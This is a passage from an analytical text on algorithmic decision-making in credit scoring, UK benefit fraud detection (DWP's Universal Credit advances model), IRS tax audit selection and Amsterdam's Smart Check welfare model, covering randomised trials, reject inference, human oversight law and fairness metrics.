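Karlan and Zinman ran a similar experiment with First Macro Bank, which lends to small-business owners on the outskirts of Manila. This time a scoring program made the random choice directly, as they explain in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*. It scored applicants from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer applicants. It rejected everyone below 31 and approved everyone above 59. It randomly approved 60 percent of applicants who scored 31 to 45 and 85 percent of those who scored 46 to 59. Of the 1,601 people in these two groups, it approved 1,272 and refused 329.

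Here too, some approved applicants (351) never received a loan, some because later checks found discrepancies and others because they changed their minds. At one branch, an account officer found the program's files and altered both the assignments and the applicants' data. The researchers discovered this in an audit and dropped the branch from the study.

The loans did not help businesses grow. After 11 to 22 months, approved applicants had 0.1 fewer businesses per household than refused ones and 0.27 (31 percent) fewer paid employees. Their overall well-being was slightly lower. But they were about 10 percentage points more likely to say that friends or family could lend them 10,000 pesos (about $220) in an emergency, and fewer held insurance such as life or property cover. Karlan and Zinman conclude that the loans mainly helped households manage risk.

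*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Nigeria with a company that lends through a smartphone app and scores applicants from data on their phones. For a random half of the people in the trial, the company ignored the score and approved everyone who raised no suspicion of fraud. Unlike the other two experiments, this one therefore included applicants who scored far below the usual threshold.

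Among applicants who would normally have been refused, automatic approval raised an index of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because these applicants reported fewer symptoms of depression. Björkegren and colleagues note that this is more than the average effect of cash transfer programmes that cost many times as much. They found no significant change in income or spending, and offering a larger first loan made no clear difference to well-being. The trial enrolled 46,937 people, but the results come from the 1,618 who answered a text message, completed a telephone survey and had a credit score. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for different response rates between the groups, but people who replied to the message may still differ from those who ignored it.

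| | South Africa | Manila | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Employees | Small-business owners | Users of a loan app |
| Typical first loan | $127 for 4 months | $220 for 13 weeks | $15 for 28 days |
| Annual interest rate | 200% | Over 60% | 195–287% |
| Surveyed | 626 | 1,113 | 1,618 |
| Time until survey | 6–12 months | 11–22 months | About 3 months |
| Work and income | More people in work | Fewer businesses and employees | No clear change |
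| Well-being | Less hunger, more stress | Slightly lower | Fewer symptoms of depression |

The timing of the surveys may explain part of the contrast. When the Nigerian survey took place, borrowers had yet to repay 46 percent of their credit, whereas the South African loans had already fallen due. Borrowing may bring relief at first and strain later. But the borrowers, loan sizes and questions also differed, so comparing the three trials can't test that idea.

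A model trained to predict default would not measure any of these effects on borrowers. The South African lender could decide whether to relax its standards by looking only at its profits. But a government considering a limit on interest rates also has to weigh jobs and hunger against stress, and it can't learn how to do that from repayment records. South Africa abolished its ceilings on such loans in 1992 and brought some of them back in 2007.

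### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Most lenders are reluctant to make loans they expect to lose money on. Many instead use the records of accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have repaid, a method called reject inference.

In one version, reweighting, the analyst groups applicants by how likely the lender was to accept them. Suppose a group contains 100 accepted applicants, of whom 80 repaid, and 300 rejected ones. The analyst counts each accepted applicant four times, which assumes that 240 of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid. In another version, extrapolation, the analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to label each rejected one as a good or bad payer, and then fits a second model to all the applicants.

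Because the lender has not observed any rejected applicants repaying or defaulting, both versions assume that they would repay at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics. If that is true, a well-specified model of the accepted applicants gives the right probabilities for the rejected ones, and guessing their outcomes adds nothing. If it is false, perhaps because loan officers rejected people for reasons they never recorded, the guesses will be wrong.

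For a period in 1997, a British credit provider accepted virtually every applicant and recorded which ones it would normally have refused. Crook and Banasik used these records in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* to compare models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad payer as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained only on applicants the provider would normally have accepted had an AUC of 0.782 when tested on all applicants. A model trained on everyone's true outcomes reached 0.784, so knowing the rejected applicants' outcomes improved the ranking very little. Reweighting the first model's training data lowered its AUC slightly, to 0.777.

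The larger problem was that testing only on accepted applicants overstated the model's accuracy. The model trained on accepted applicants classified 76 percent of cases correctly when tested on other accepted applicants, but only 71 percent when tested on all applicants. Crook and Banasik then imitated a much stricter lender that accepted only the safest fifth. Its model appeared to be right 89 percent of the time, but the true figure was 70 percent.

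Much of that strict lender's disadvantage came from not knowing what share of all applicants were bad payers. Its model was right 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.7 percent for a model trained on all applicants. When Crook and Banasik used the true share to set the strict lender's threshold, its accuracy rose to 72.6 percent, without any change to how it ranked people. A lender can estimate this share directly by approving a random sample of applicants, so it may learn more from a few hundred such loans than from elaborate guesses about thousands of rejected applications.

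*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66 percent of these borrowers defaulted, meaning that they fell at least three months behind with their payments. Among the 39,579 borrowers it had accepted in the normal way, 39 percent defaulted. Monedo usually accepted between 20 and 40 percent of applicants. If the figure was 30 percent, these default rates imply that roughly 78 percent of the people it rejected would have defaulted and 22 percent would have repaid.

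Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to measure the error in other tests. When they tested a model only on accepted loans, its estimated AUC was typically off by 0.12, a large error given that useful models mostly score between 0.5 and 1. They then included the rejected applicants in the test by assigning each one a random outcome, based on the default probability from an existing score, and averaging the results over many repetitions. This reduced the typical error to 0.01. The method doesn't require loans issued at random, but the researchers needed them to check that it worked.

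Their best method of reject inference also produced a modestly better model. Among the applicants each model would accept, the average default rate fell from 23.9 to 22.1 percent. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4 percent. In a simulation with loans averaging $375 and half of the money lost on each default, better training was worth about $3 a loan and better testing about $29. Better testing was worth more because it helped the lender choose what share of applicants to accept. These amounts depend on the assumed loan terms, but they are consistent with the British finding that a lender can lose more by misjudging a model than by training it on incomplete data.

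### Adjusting the model or replacing the underwriter

These methods help a lender improve its model, but they don't show whether its staff should be free to depart from it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied this with a company that supplies credit scores to a large group of lenders, which use them to make monthly credit decisions. The researchers designed a slider that let lenders adjust the model's output to reflect their own judgement, and gave it to a randomly chosen half of them.

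The lenders appear to have used this freedom well. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when they departed from the model's recommended credit limit, late payments later fell by more than on other accounts, and customers placed larger orders. These lenders sell goods to the businesses they lend to, so they may learn of a customer's plans or troubles before these appear in the model's data. Lenders received the slider at random but chose when to move it. Comparing all the lenders who had it with all those who did not therefore gives stronger evidence than comparing adjusted accounts with unadjusted ones, for the same reason as in South Africa.

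Staff did worse than an algorithm in a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares loans for which staff decided whether to lend and on what terms with loans for which an algorithm decided. An earlier version of the study gives the sample as 140,000 randomly assigned applications. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and defaulted 6.8 percent less often. If 10 percent of the staff's loans defaulted, about 9.3 percent of the algorithm's would. The algorithm also charged higher interest rates, so not all of the extra profit came from choosing safer borrowers.

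Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. This fits Meehl's finding that people often perceive the relevant facts but combine them badly.

Incentives may also have contributed, since the gap was wider near thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. According to slides on the study, loan officers can have reasons to manipulate the facts on a file to get an application approved. In South Africa, by contrast, pay linked to loan performance seems to have led staff to refuse applicants who would have been profitable. If badly designed pay is causing poor overrides, changing the pay may help more than changing the model.

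The two experiments are compatible because they tested different things. The car lender compared people with an algorithm, while the slider let people adjust a model's output. The lenders using the slider also had continuing relationships with their customers, whereas a car underwriter usually knows an applicant only from a file. Lenders' private information about their customers is therefore a plausible explanation for the different results, though neither experiment isolated its effect.

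Some companies have abandoned full automation. A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, relied on human experts until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 until mid-2023. Since then, its loan officers have made the final decision with the model's help, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* and in a 2026 presentation. Comparing the three periods can't show which arrangement is best, because the economy and the applicants also changed.

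### The law on who decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

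The word "solely" seemed to let credit agencies and banks avoid the rule easily. A credit agency could say that it only calculates scores and that the bank makes the decision, and the bank could have an employee sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general explanation but withheld the details as a trade secret.

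The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would be left without protection, because the bank usually can't explain a score that another company has calculated. They did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. On their reasoning, a lender's override rate could become evidence, because it is hard to argue that officers are making the decision if they almost never depart from the score.

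The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every loan, or evidence that human intervention improves the decisions.

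These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, as part of a package known as the digital omnibus. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that requiring human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. Reviewers often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of a model's output do not reliably help them tell the difference. Green argues that requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the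 system to the employee who signs off its decisions. Britain's benefits department, for instance, presents human review as a safeguard on its fraud models. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence, before they start, that their staff can oversee it as proposed.

Green writes about government, but the car-loan experiment gives lenders a similar reason for doubt. If the law had required an underwriter to make the final decision on every application, the riskiest loans might well have turned out worse. But the way an employer sets up the task also seems to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically rather than accept them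 automatically.

Requiring human involvement can also be justified because it lets applicants correct mistakes, whatever its effect on average accuracy. Suppose a credit file attributes someone else's unpaid debt to an applicant with the same name. Neither the model nor an employee who reviews the same file can detect the error. The applicant can point it out, but somebody must have the authority to listen and change the result. This kind of review adds a new fact that is specific and easy to check, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example, whereas routine approval of every decision usually adds no information. The right to contest a decision under Article 22 is therefore easier to defend on the evidence than a rule that a person must sign every refusal, although it helps only applicants who know about a mistake and complain.

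## Benefit claims and tax returns: checking random cases as well as flagged ones

A lender has to risk money to find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Benefits offices and tax agencies usually know too little about the cases they pass, but they can learn more by checking some at random. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks a random sample of requests for advance benefit payments, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks a random sample of tax returns.

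### A model for urgent payments

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It then opened online applications, which fraudsters exploited. Auditors estimated that there were about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

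As part of its response, DWP introduced a machine learning model in 2021–22. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* says DWP trained it on past claims and fraud referrals. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If that probability is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request. A claimant who is turned down can ask again, and the refusal doesn't end their claim for the benefit itself.

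In the year to March 2025, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's assessment of the model's fairness over that year, caseworkers review the high-risk requests mixed with a random control sample, which includes requests the model rated low-risk. They see no risk rating and are not told that a model made the referral.

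### Why staff don't see the score

DWP wants to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects to find. Suppose a model is no better than chance, so 2 percent of the requests it flags are fraudulent, the same as in a random sample. A caseworker who sees "high risk" may mistake a smudged payslip for a forgery. If staff wrongly refuse another 2 percent of flagged requests in this way, the refusal rate rises to 4 percent and the model appears twice as good as chance. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP also feeds the results of reviews back into the model, so the next version would learn from these mistakes and flag more people with smudged payslips.

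Hiding the rating would achieve little if every request in the queue came from the high-risk group, because staff would soon work out that any request referred to them was rated high-risk. Including random requests leaves them unsure of the rating, though experienced staff might still recognise the kinds of request the model tends to pick.

Blinding also has a drawback, because caseworkers who can't see the score can't learn from it. In the early test with college counsellors that Meehl described, the weakest forecasters improved most when they could consult the equation, but DWP's caseworkers don't have that help. They also can't override the model in the usual sense, since someone who approves a flagged request doesn't know that the model rated it as risky. DWP calls the human decision its "ultimate safeguard", and staff can protect an individual claimant by looking carefully at the evidence.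 But staff don't know which cases the model selected, so only the analysts who compare the two groups are well placed to notice that it is going wrong.

### What a threefold gain means

Over the year, staff refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the control sample. DWP says it combines low-risk and high-risk requests in the control sample "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, with no weighting, the ratio could not exceed two, because the sample's refusal rate would be half the high-risk rate even if staff refused no low-risk requests. DWP more likely draws the same fraction of each kind, so that the sample resembles requests as a whole, or weights the results to achieve this.

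The assessment gives the ratio but not the two refusal rates behind it. If staff refused 2 percent of the control sample, for example, a threefold gain would mean they refused 6 percent of flagged requests. For every 100 people whose payments the model delayed, caseworkers would have considered 94 legitimate claimants.

The number of people affected depends heavily on this missing rate. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, wrote to MPs after giving evidence to them that staff had refused about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). If staff refused 6 percent of flagged requests, the model held up about 117,000 and staff approved about 110,000 of them. If they refused 30 percent, it held up about 23,000 and staff approved about 16,000.

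A refusal rate of 6 percent could still justify the checks, because a flag leads to a review, which does much less harm than a refusal. If a review costs £20 in staff time and inconvenience and always stops a fraudulent £570 advance, it is worth making when the probability of fraud exceeds 20 / 570, or 3.5 percent. But someone has to put a monetary value on the harm of making a person with no money for food wait another day. DWP reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff went on to approve, though the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were.

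The threefold gain also leaves open how much fraud the model misses. If it flags a share f of all requests, and flagged requests are fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in general, then

share of fraud caught = 2.9 × f.

A model that flags 1 percent of requests would catch about 3 percent of the fraud, and one that flags 10 percent would catch 29 percent. In its transparency record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withholds details of how often it uses the model, on the grounds that they could help criminals.

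### Some groups were referred more often

DWP also compared groups of claimants by how likely the model was to refer their requests and how likely those referrals were to be right. A referral counted as right if the caseworker refused the request. Each figure below is relative to a comparison group, which has the value 1.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was right |
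|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were right only a little over half as often. The figure of 49 for the oldest group is less concerning because people over 65 can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1 percent of the data. The model was more than twice as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, but those referrals were no more likely to be right. DWP concluded that the model was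 "not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it. DWP's later *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to MPs and dated 10 July 2026, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

DWP checked whether the two figures for a group moved in the same direction, which is a weak test. DWP counts the result for couples as good because both figures are below 1. But if 6 percent of referrals of single people were right, only about 1.4 percent of referrals of couples would be. The model seems to refer couples on much weaker evidence.

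The result for non-UK nationals, which DWP marked as a problem, is harder to judge. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, and 6 of those referrals are right. At the published ratios, it would refer 227 of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and about 13 would be right. The referrals are about equally accurate for both groups. But the model would hold up 94 legitimate requests from UK nationals and 214 from non-UK nationals, so a non-UK national with a legitimate request is more than twice as likely to face a check. Both comparisons are reasonable ways to define fairness, and the choice between them also arose in Amsterdam and in Dutch checks on student grants.

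DWP treats a high success rate among a group's referrals as a sign that fraud is common among that group's requests. The success rate and the fraud rate can differ because the model decides which requests staff look at. Comparing refusal rates among randomly chosen requests from each group in the control sample would give better evidence, if the sample were large enough.

The department has no results for race, sex or disability. It asks claimants optional questions about these characteristics, but fewer than 70 percent of those referred as high-risk gave usable answers, and 70 percent is the minimum DWP considers reliable. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

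The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the treatment of foreign nationals in August 2026. The IMA had seen classified evidence from DWP that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, according to its report *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage. But the evidence about the model's inputs doesn't explain the published gap in referrals. A model that never receives a person's nationality can still refer foreigners more often if it uses facts that tend to differ between foreigners and other claimants, such as how long someone has had a bank account.

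### The caseworker as the yardstick

All these results assume the caseworker's decision is correct. If a genuine claimant can't produce a document and the caseworker refuses the advance, DWP's analysis counts the referral as correct. Blinding prevents staff from treating flagged requests more harshly than random ones, but it can't reveal mistakes they make in both groups.

Suppose 4 percent of flagged requests from both UK and non-UK nationals are fraudulent, and staff detect all of them. Staff also refuse another 2 percent of the flagged requests from non-UK nationals because they don't recognise the foreign paperwork. The model's referrals will then appear to be right 6 percent of the time for non-UK nationals and 4 percent for UK nationals, so it will seem better at spotting fraud by foreigners. A third of the non-UK nationals refused will have done nothing wrong. If DWP trains the next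 model on these decisions, that model may refer more people with similar paperwork. The control sample won't expose the mistake, because the same staff review it in the same way. A forged document good enough to fool every caseworker would cause the opposite error, because DWP would count the fraud as a legitimate request in both the flagged cases and the control sample.

To find such errors, DWP would need evidence that doesn't depend on the first caseworker. Investigators could examine a random sample of refusals and approvals more thoroughly, or analysts could count how many people refused an advance later proved to have a genuine claim. The fairness assessment doesn't report either check.

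### Whether the model is worth having

DWP argues that it has a duty to protect public money and that the alternatives to using a model are worse. It could do nothing about fraud, or demand evidence from everyone who asks for an advance, which would delay every honest claimant. A model that concentrates checks on the riskiest requests spares most people those checks, and a person still makes every decision.

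Schofield put the savings that DWP can attribute directly to the model at less than £5 million over three years, which is at most about £700 for each refused request. Trendall notes that the refusals amount to less than 0.2 percent of advances and that DWP would not say whether the model has saved more than it cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questioned whether the model is proportionate given these figures.

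In the letter that disclosed these savings, Schofield also argued that the department's fraud controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. DWP estimated fraud on advances at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. These estimates overlap too much to establish a fall. The ranges are wide because DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure fraud on advances and infers the figure from its wider fraud statistics. The model's control sample doesn't provide this measurement, presumably because a caseworker's quick decision before payment is less reliable than a full investigation.

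Fraudsters who expect a check may also give up before they apply, and they would not appear among the 7,000 refusals. To measure this deterrent effect, DWP would have to turn the model off in some areas, or for some periods, and announce it. Exempting individual requests at random wouldn't be enough, because fraudsters wouldn't know which requests were exempt, and the model would deter exempt and non-exempt requests equally. Turning the model off would be expensive if it works, and a department that lost more than £100 million to this kind of fraud would understandably hesitate.

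In *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the Public Law Project complained that an automated system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The later figures partly support this. Older people and foreign nationals were referred more often, but claimants who reported an illness were referred much less often than others. DWP warns that a reported illness is not the same as a disability. The critics' case is strongest on secrecy, because outsiders could not check any of this until DWP published its analysis in July 2025, four years after it started using the model.

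### When flagged and random claims get different reviews

DWP also re-examines existing Universal Credit claims in a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review. It picks most of these claims using simple rules based on signs of error. In 2024–25 reviewers found mistakes in 20 percent of them, compared with 24 percent in the random sample of claims that DWP checks every year for its fraud statistics. Taken at face value, these figures mean the department would have found more mistakes by picking claims at random.

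The comparison is misleading because, as DWP told the National Audit Office, the random checks record any error of 10 pence or more, while the targeted reviews look for larger ones. In a separate analysis, DWP said that targeting raised the share of claims with errors by about 12 percentage points. Depending on the comparison, the rules appear either much better than chance or slightly worse. The control sample for advances avoids this problem because the same staff review both kinds of request under the same rules.

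Reviewers found mistakes less often than DWP expected in each of the programme's first three years, but the programme saved an estimated £581 million, more than its target. It cost about £358 million. A team could find mistakes more often by looking for small, common ones, but it might save more money by looking for a few expensive errors, even if more of its reviews found nothing.

DWP may soon use a model for part of this selection. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister saying in October 2026 that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The minister had been asked for referral rates by protected characteristic but gave none. The advances model is consistent with this statement only because it refers requests to a caseworker for review rather than to a fraud investigator. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To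 Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, with staff making all the decisions. DWP could test whether that model beats the existing rules by sending reviewers a mixture of claims picked by the model, by the rules and at random, without telling them how each claim was picked.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) would first have to decide what the model should look for, because the annual random checks also find people who are paid too little. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025–26, of which £6.8 billion was fraud. It underpaid £1.2 billion through its own mistakes, and claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion through their own. A model trained to predict overpayments would not flag these people, however accurate it was.

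### Random tax audits in the United States

The IRS faces a similar choice when it selects tax returns to audit. Each year, its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, whether or not they look suspicious. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve how it selects other audits. The program samples some kinds of return at higher rates than others, so analysts weight the results, as Stripe does with the payments it releases.

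In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used these audits, along with ordinary tax and audit records, to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so those who select the audits don't know it. This missing data has also made it hard to study who benefits from tax breaks such as the mortgage interest deduction, according to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023).

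The researchers therefore used each person's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. One method divides each audit between the groups according to these probabilities. An audit of someone with a 60 percent probability of being Black counts as 0.6 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.4 of an audit of a non-Black taxpayer. This tends to understate the gap between the groups. If ten people each have a 50 percent probability of being Black and the IRS audits only the Black ones, the method splits the audits evenly and shows no difference.

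Another way is to measure how steeply audit rates rise as the probability rises. This overstates the gap if people of any race are audited more often when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The two methods gave the lower and upper ends of the range, and the gap is large even at the lower end.

Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which low-income workers can receive as cash even if they owe no tax. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), an earlier study of IRS data, shows that audit rates in 2014 spiked among people with very low incomes and that audits related to this credit accounted for nearly all of the spike. The IRS also audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, so the gap wasn't only because more Black taxpayers claimed the credit.

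Ordinary audit records can't show why the IRS audited Black taxpayers at higher rates, because they contain outcomes only for the people it chose to audit. The random audits gave Elzayn and colleagues outcomes for returns that no selection rule had picked. They could then apply a different rule to those returns and calculate whom it would have selected and how much unpaid tax it would have uncovered. When they chose returns to find as much unpaid tax as possible, Black taxpayers would not have been audited at higher rates than others, so greater underpayment by Black taxpayers can't account for the gap.

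The rules that did tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers had other aims, such as avoiding audits that find nothing, or looking for wrongly claimed refundable credits instead of all unpaid tax. Limiting how many of the more complicated EITC returns could be audited had the same effect.

### Choosing what an audit should find

An invented example shows why these aims matter. A tax office can audit three kinds of return and has the following averages from random audits.

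| Type of taxpayer | Audits that find an error | Wrong credits found per audit | All unpaid tax found per audit | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who claims a credit | 50% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $100 |
| Self-employed person who claims a credit | 40% | $1,200 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Wealthy business owner | 30% | $0 | $9,000 | $3,000 |

If the office wants to find errors as often as possible, or to find wrongly claimed credits, it will audit employees, and a hundred audits will recover $200,000. If it wants to recover as much unpaid tax as possible, it will audit wealthy business owners instead and recover $900,000 from the same number of audits. Even if it has to audit people who claim credits, it can recover $400,000 by auditing the self-employed instead of employees.

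Suppose Black claimants are more likely to be employees and other claimants are more likely to run small businesses. The first two aims will lead to more audits of Black claimants, even though the model receives no information about race and predicts exactly what its designers chose.

Auditing employees looks like the better use of public money if the office has a fixed budget rather than a fixed number of audits. With $30,000, it can audit 300 employees and recover $600,000, or ten business owners and recover $90,000. An IRS audit of a simple credit claim is often little more than a letter asking for documents, while a business audit takes a trained examiner much longer. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* found that focusing narrowly on the revenue recovered per dollar spent can put more of the audit burden on people with lower incomes. It also found that predicting the amount of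 unpaid tax, rather than whether a tax return contains any error, shifted audits towards people with high incomes and brought in more revenue.

Income is hard to measure here because someone who hides most of their earnings looks poor on their tax return. The random audits correct for this. When *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* grouped people by the income auditors established instead of the income they had reported, the average extra tax rose in the highest group and fell in the lower ones.

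There are good reasons to audit refundable credits. The government pays them out in cash, the money is hard to recover, and Congress expects agencies to reduce improper payments. But a family that depends on the credit may suffer more from a delayed refund than a wealthy business owner does from an audit. Officials can use the random audits to estimate how much revenue a policy would give up and which groups it would affect, but not to decide how much revenue is worth giving up to treat people more equally, or whether stopping a wrong payment matters more than collecting an unpaid tax of the same size. Congress or officials who answer to the public should make those choices openly, because otherwise an analyst will make them by choosing which measure to use.

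Tax examiners, like DWP's caseworkers, sometimes get cases wrong. They can miss income that passes through a chain of companies or sits in a foreign account, so even random audits probably understate evasion by the rich. In ordinary audits by letter, people who don't reply usually lose the credit whether or not they were entitled to it, and the IRS records an error. A model trained on those results would partly learn to predict who doesn't reply.

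### How the IRS responded

In May 2023 IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. He also said that the IRS does not consider race when it selects audits, which is true and which the researchers had never disputed.

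In September of that year, Werfel announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of audits by letter focused on the EITC and some other refundable credits, and that it was changing how it selected the remaining EITC audits. The agency was also planning more audits of wealthy people and large businesses, with extra money Congress provided in 2022.

That plan depended on trained examiners. Congress later took back much of the extra money, and the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in June 2025 that the agency's workforce had shrunk by about a quarter since the start of the year. With fewer people who can audit a complicated business, the IRS has a stronger financial reason to return to cheap audits by letter, even if nobody there decides that people who claim tax credits deserve more scrutiny.

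## Amsterdam and the Dutch student-grant agency: choosing what counts as fair

DWP published its fairness figures four years after it started using its model. Amsterdam tested a similar model for bias before using it on live welfare applications, and corrected the bias it found. But it abandoned the model after different biases appeared in a 2023 pilot.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model intended to eventually take over the caseworkers'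 first check. The city wanted it to flag fewer people than the caseworkers did, find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

### Building Smart Check and correcting its bias

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a clue to ethnic background. It also chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check, one employee then checked whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the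 final decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, identifies two weaknesses in this data. City staff had judged which cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted these judgements were partly subjective. The model could therefore learn the staff's biases, as DWP's model could. Staff had also judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people on welfare.

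The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

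To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases influenced it more than others. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 50 of 100 Western cases deserved investigation. The city could count each deserving non-Western case as slightly less than one case and each of the other 40 as slightly more, and do the reverse for the Western cases. With the right weights, 55 percent of each group's weighted cases would deserve investigation, and the model would be less likely to associate non-Western applicants with errors.

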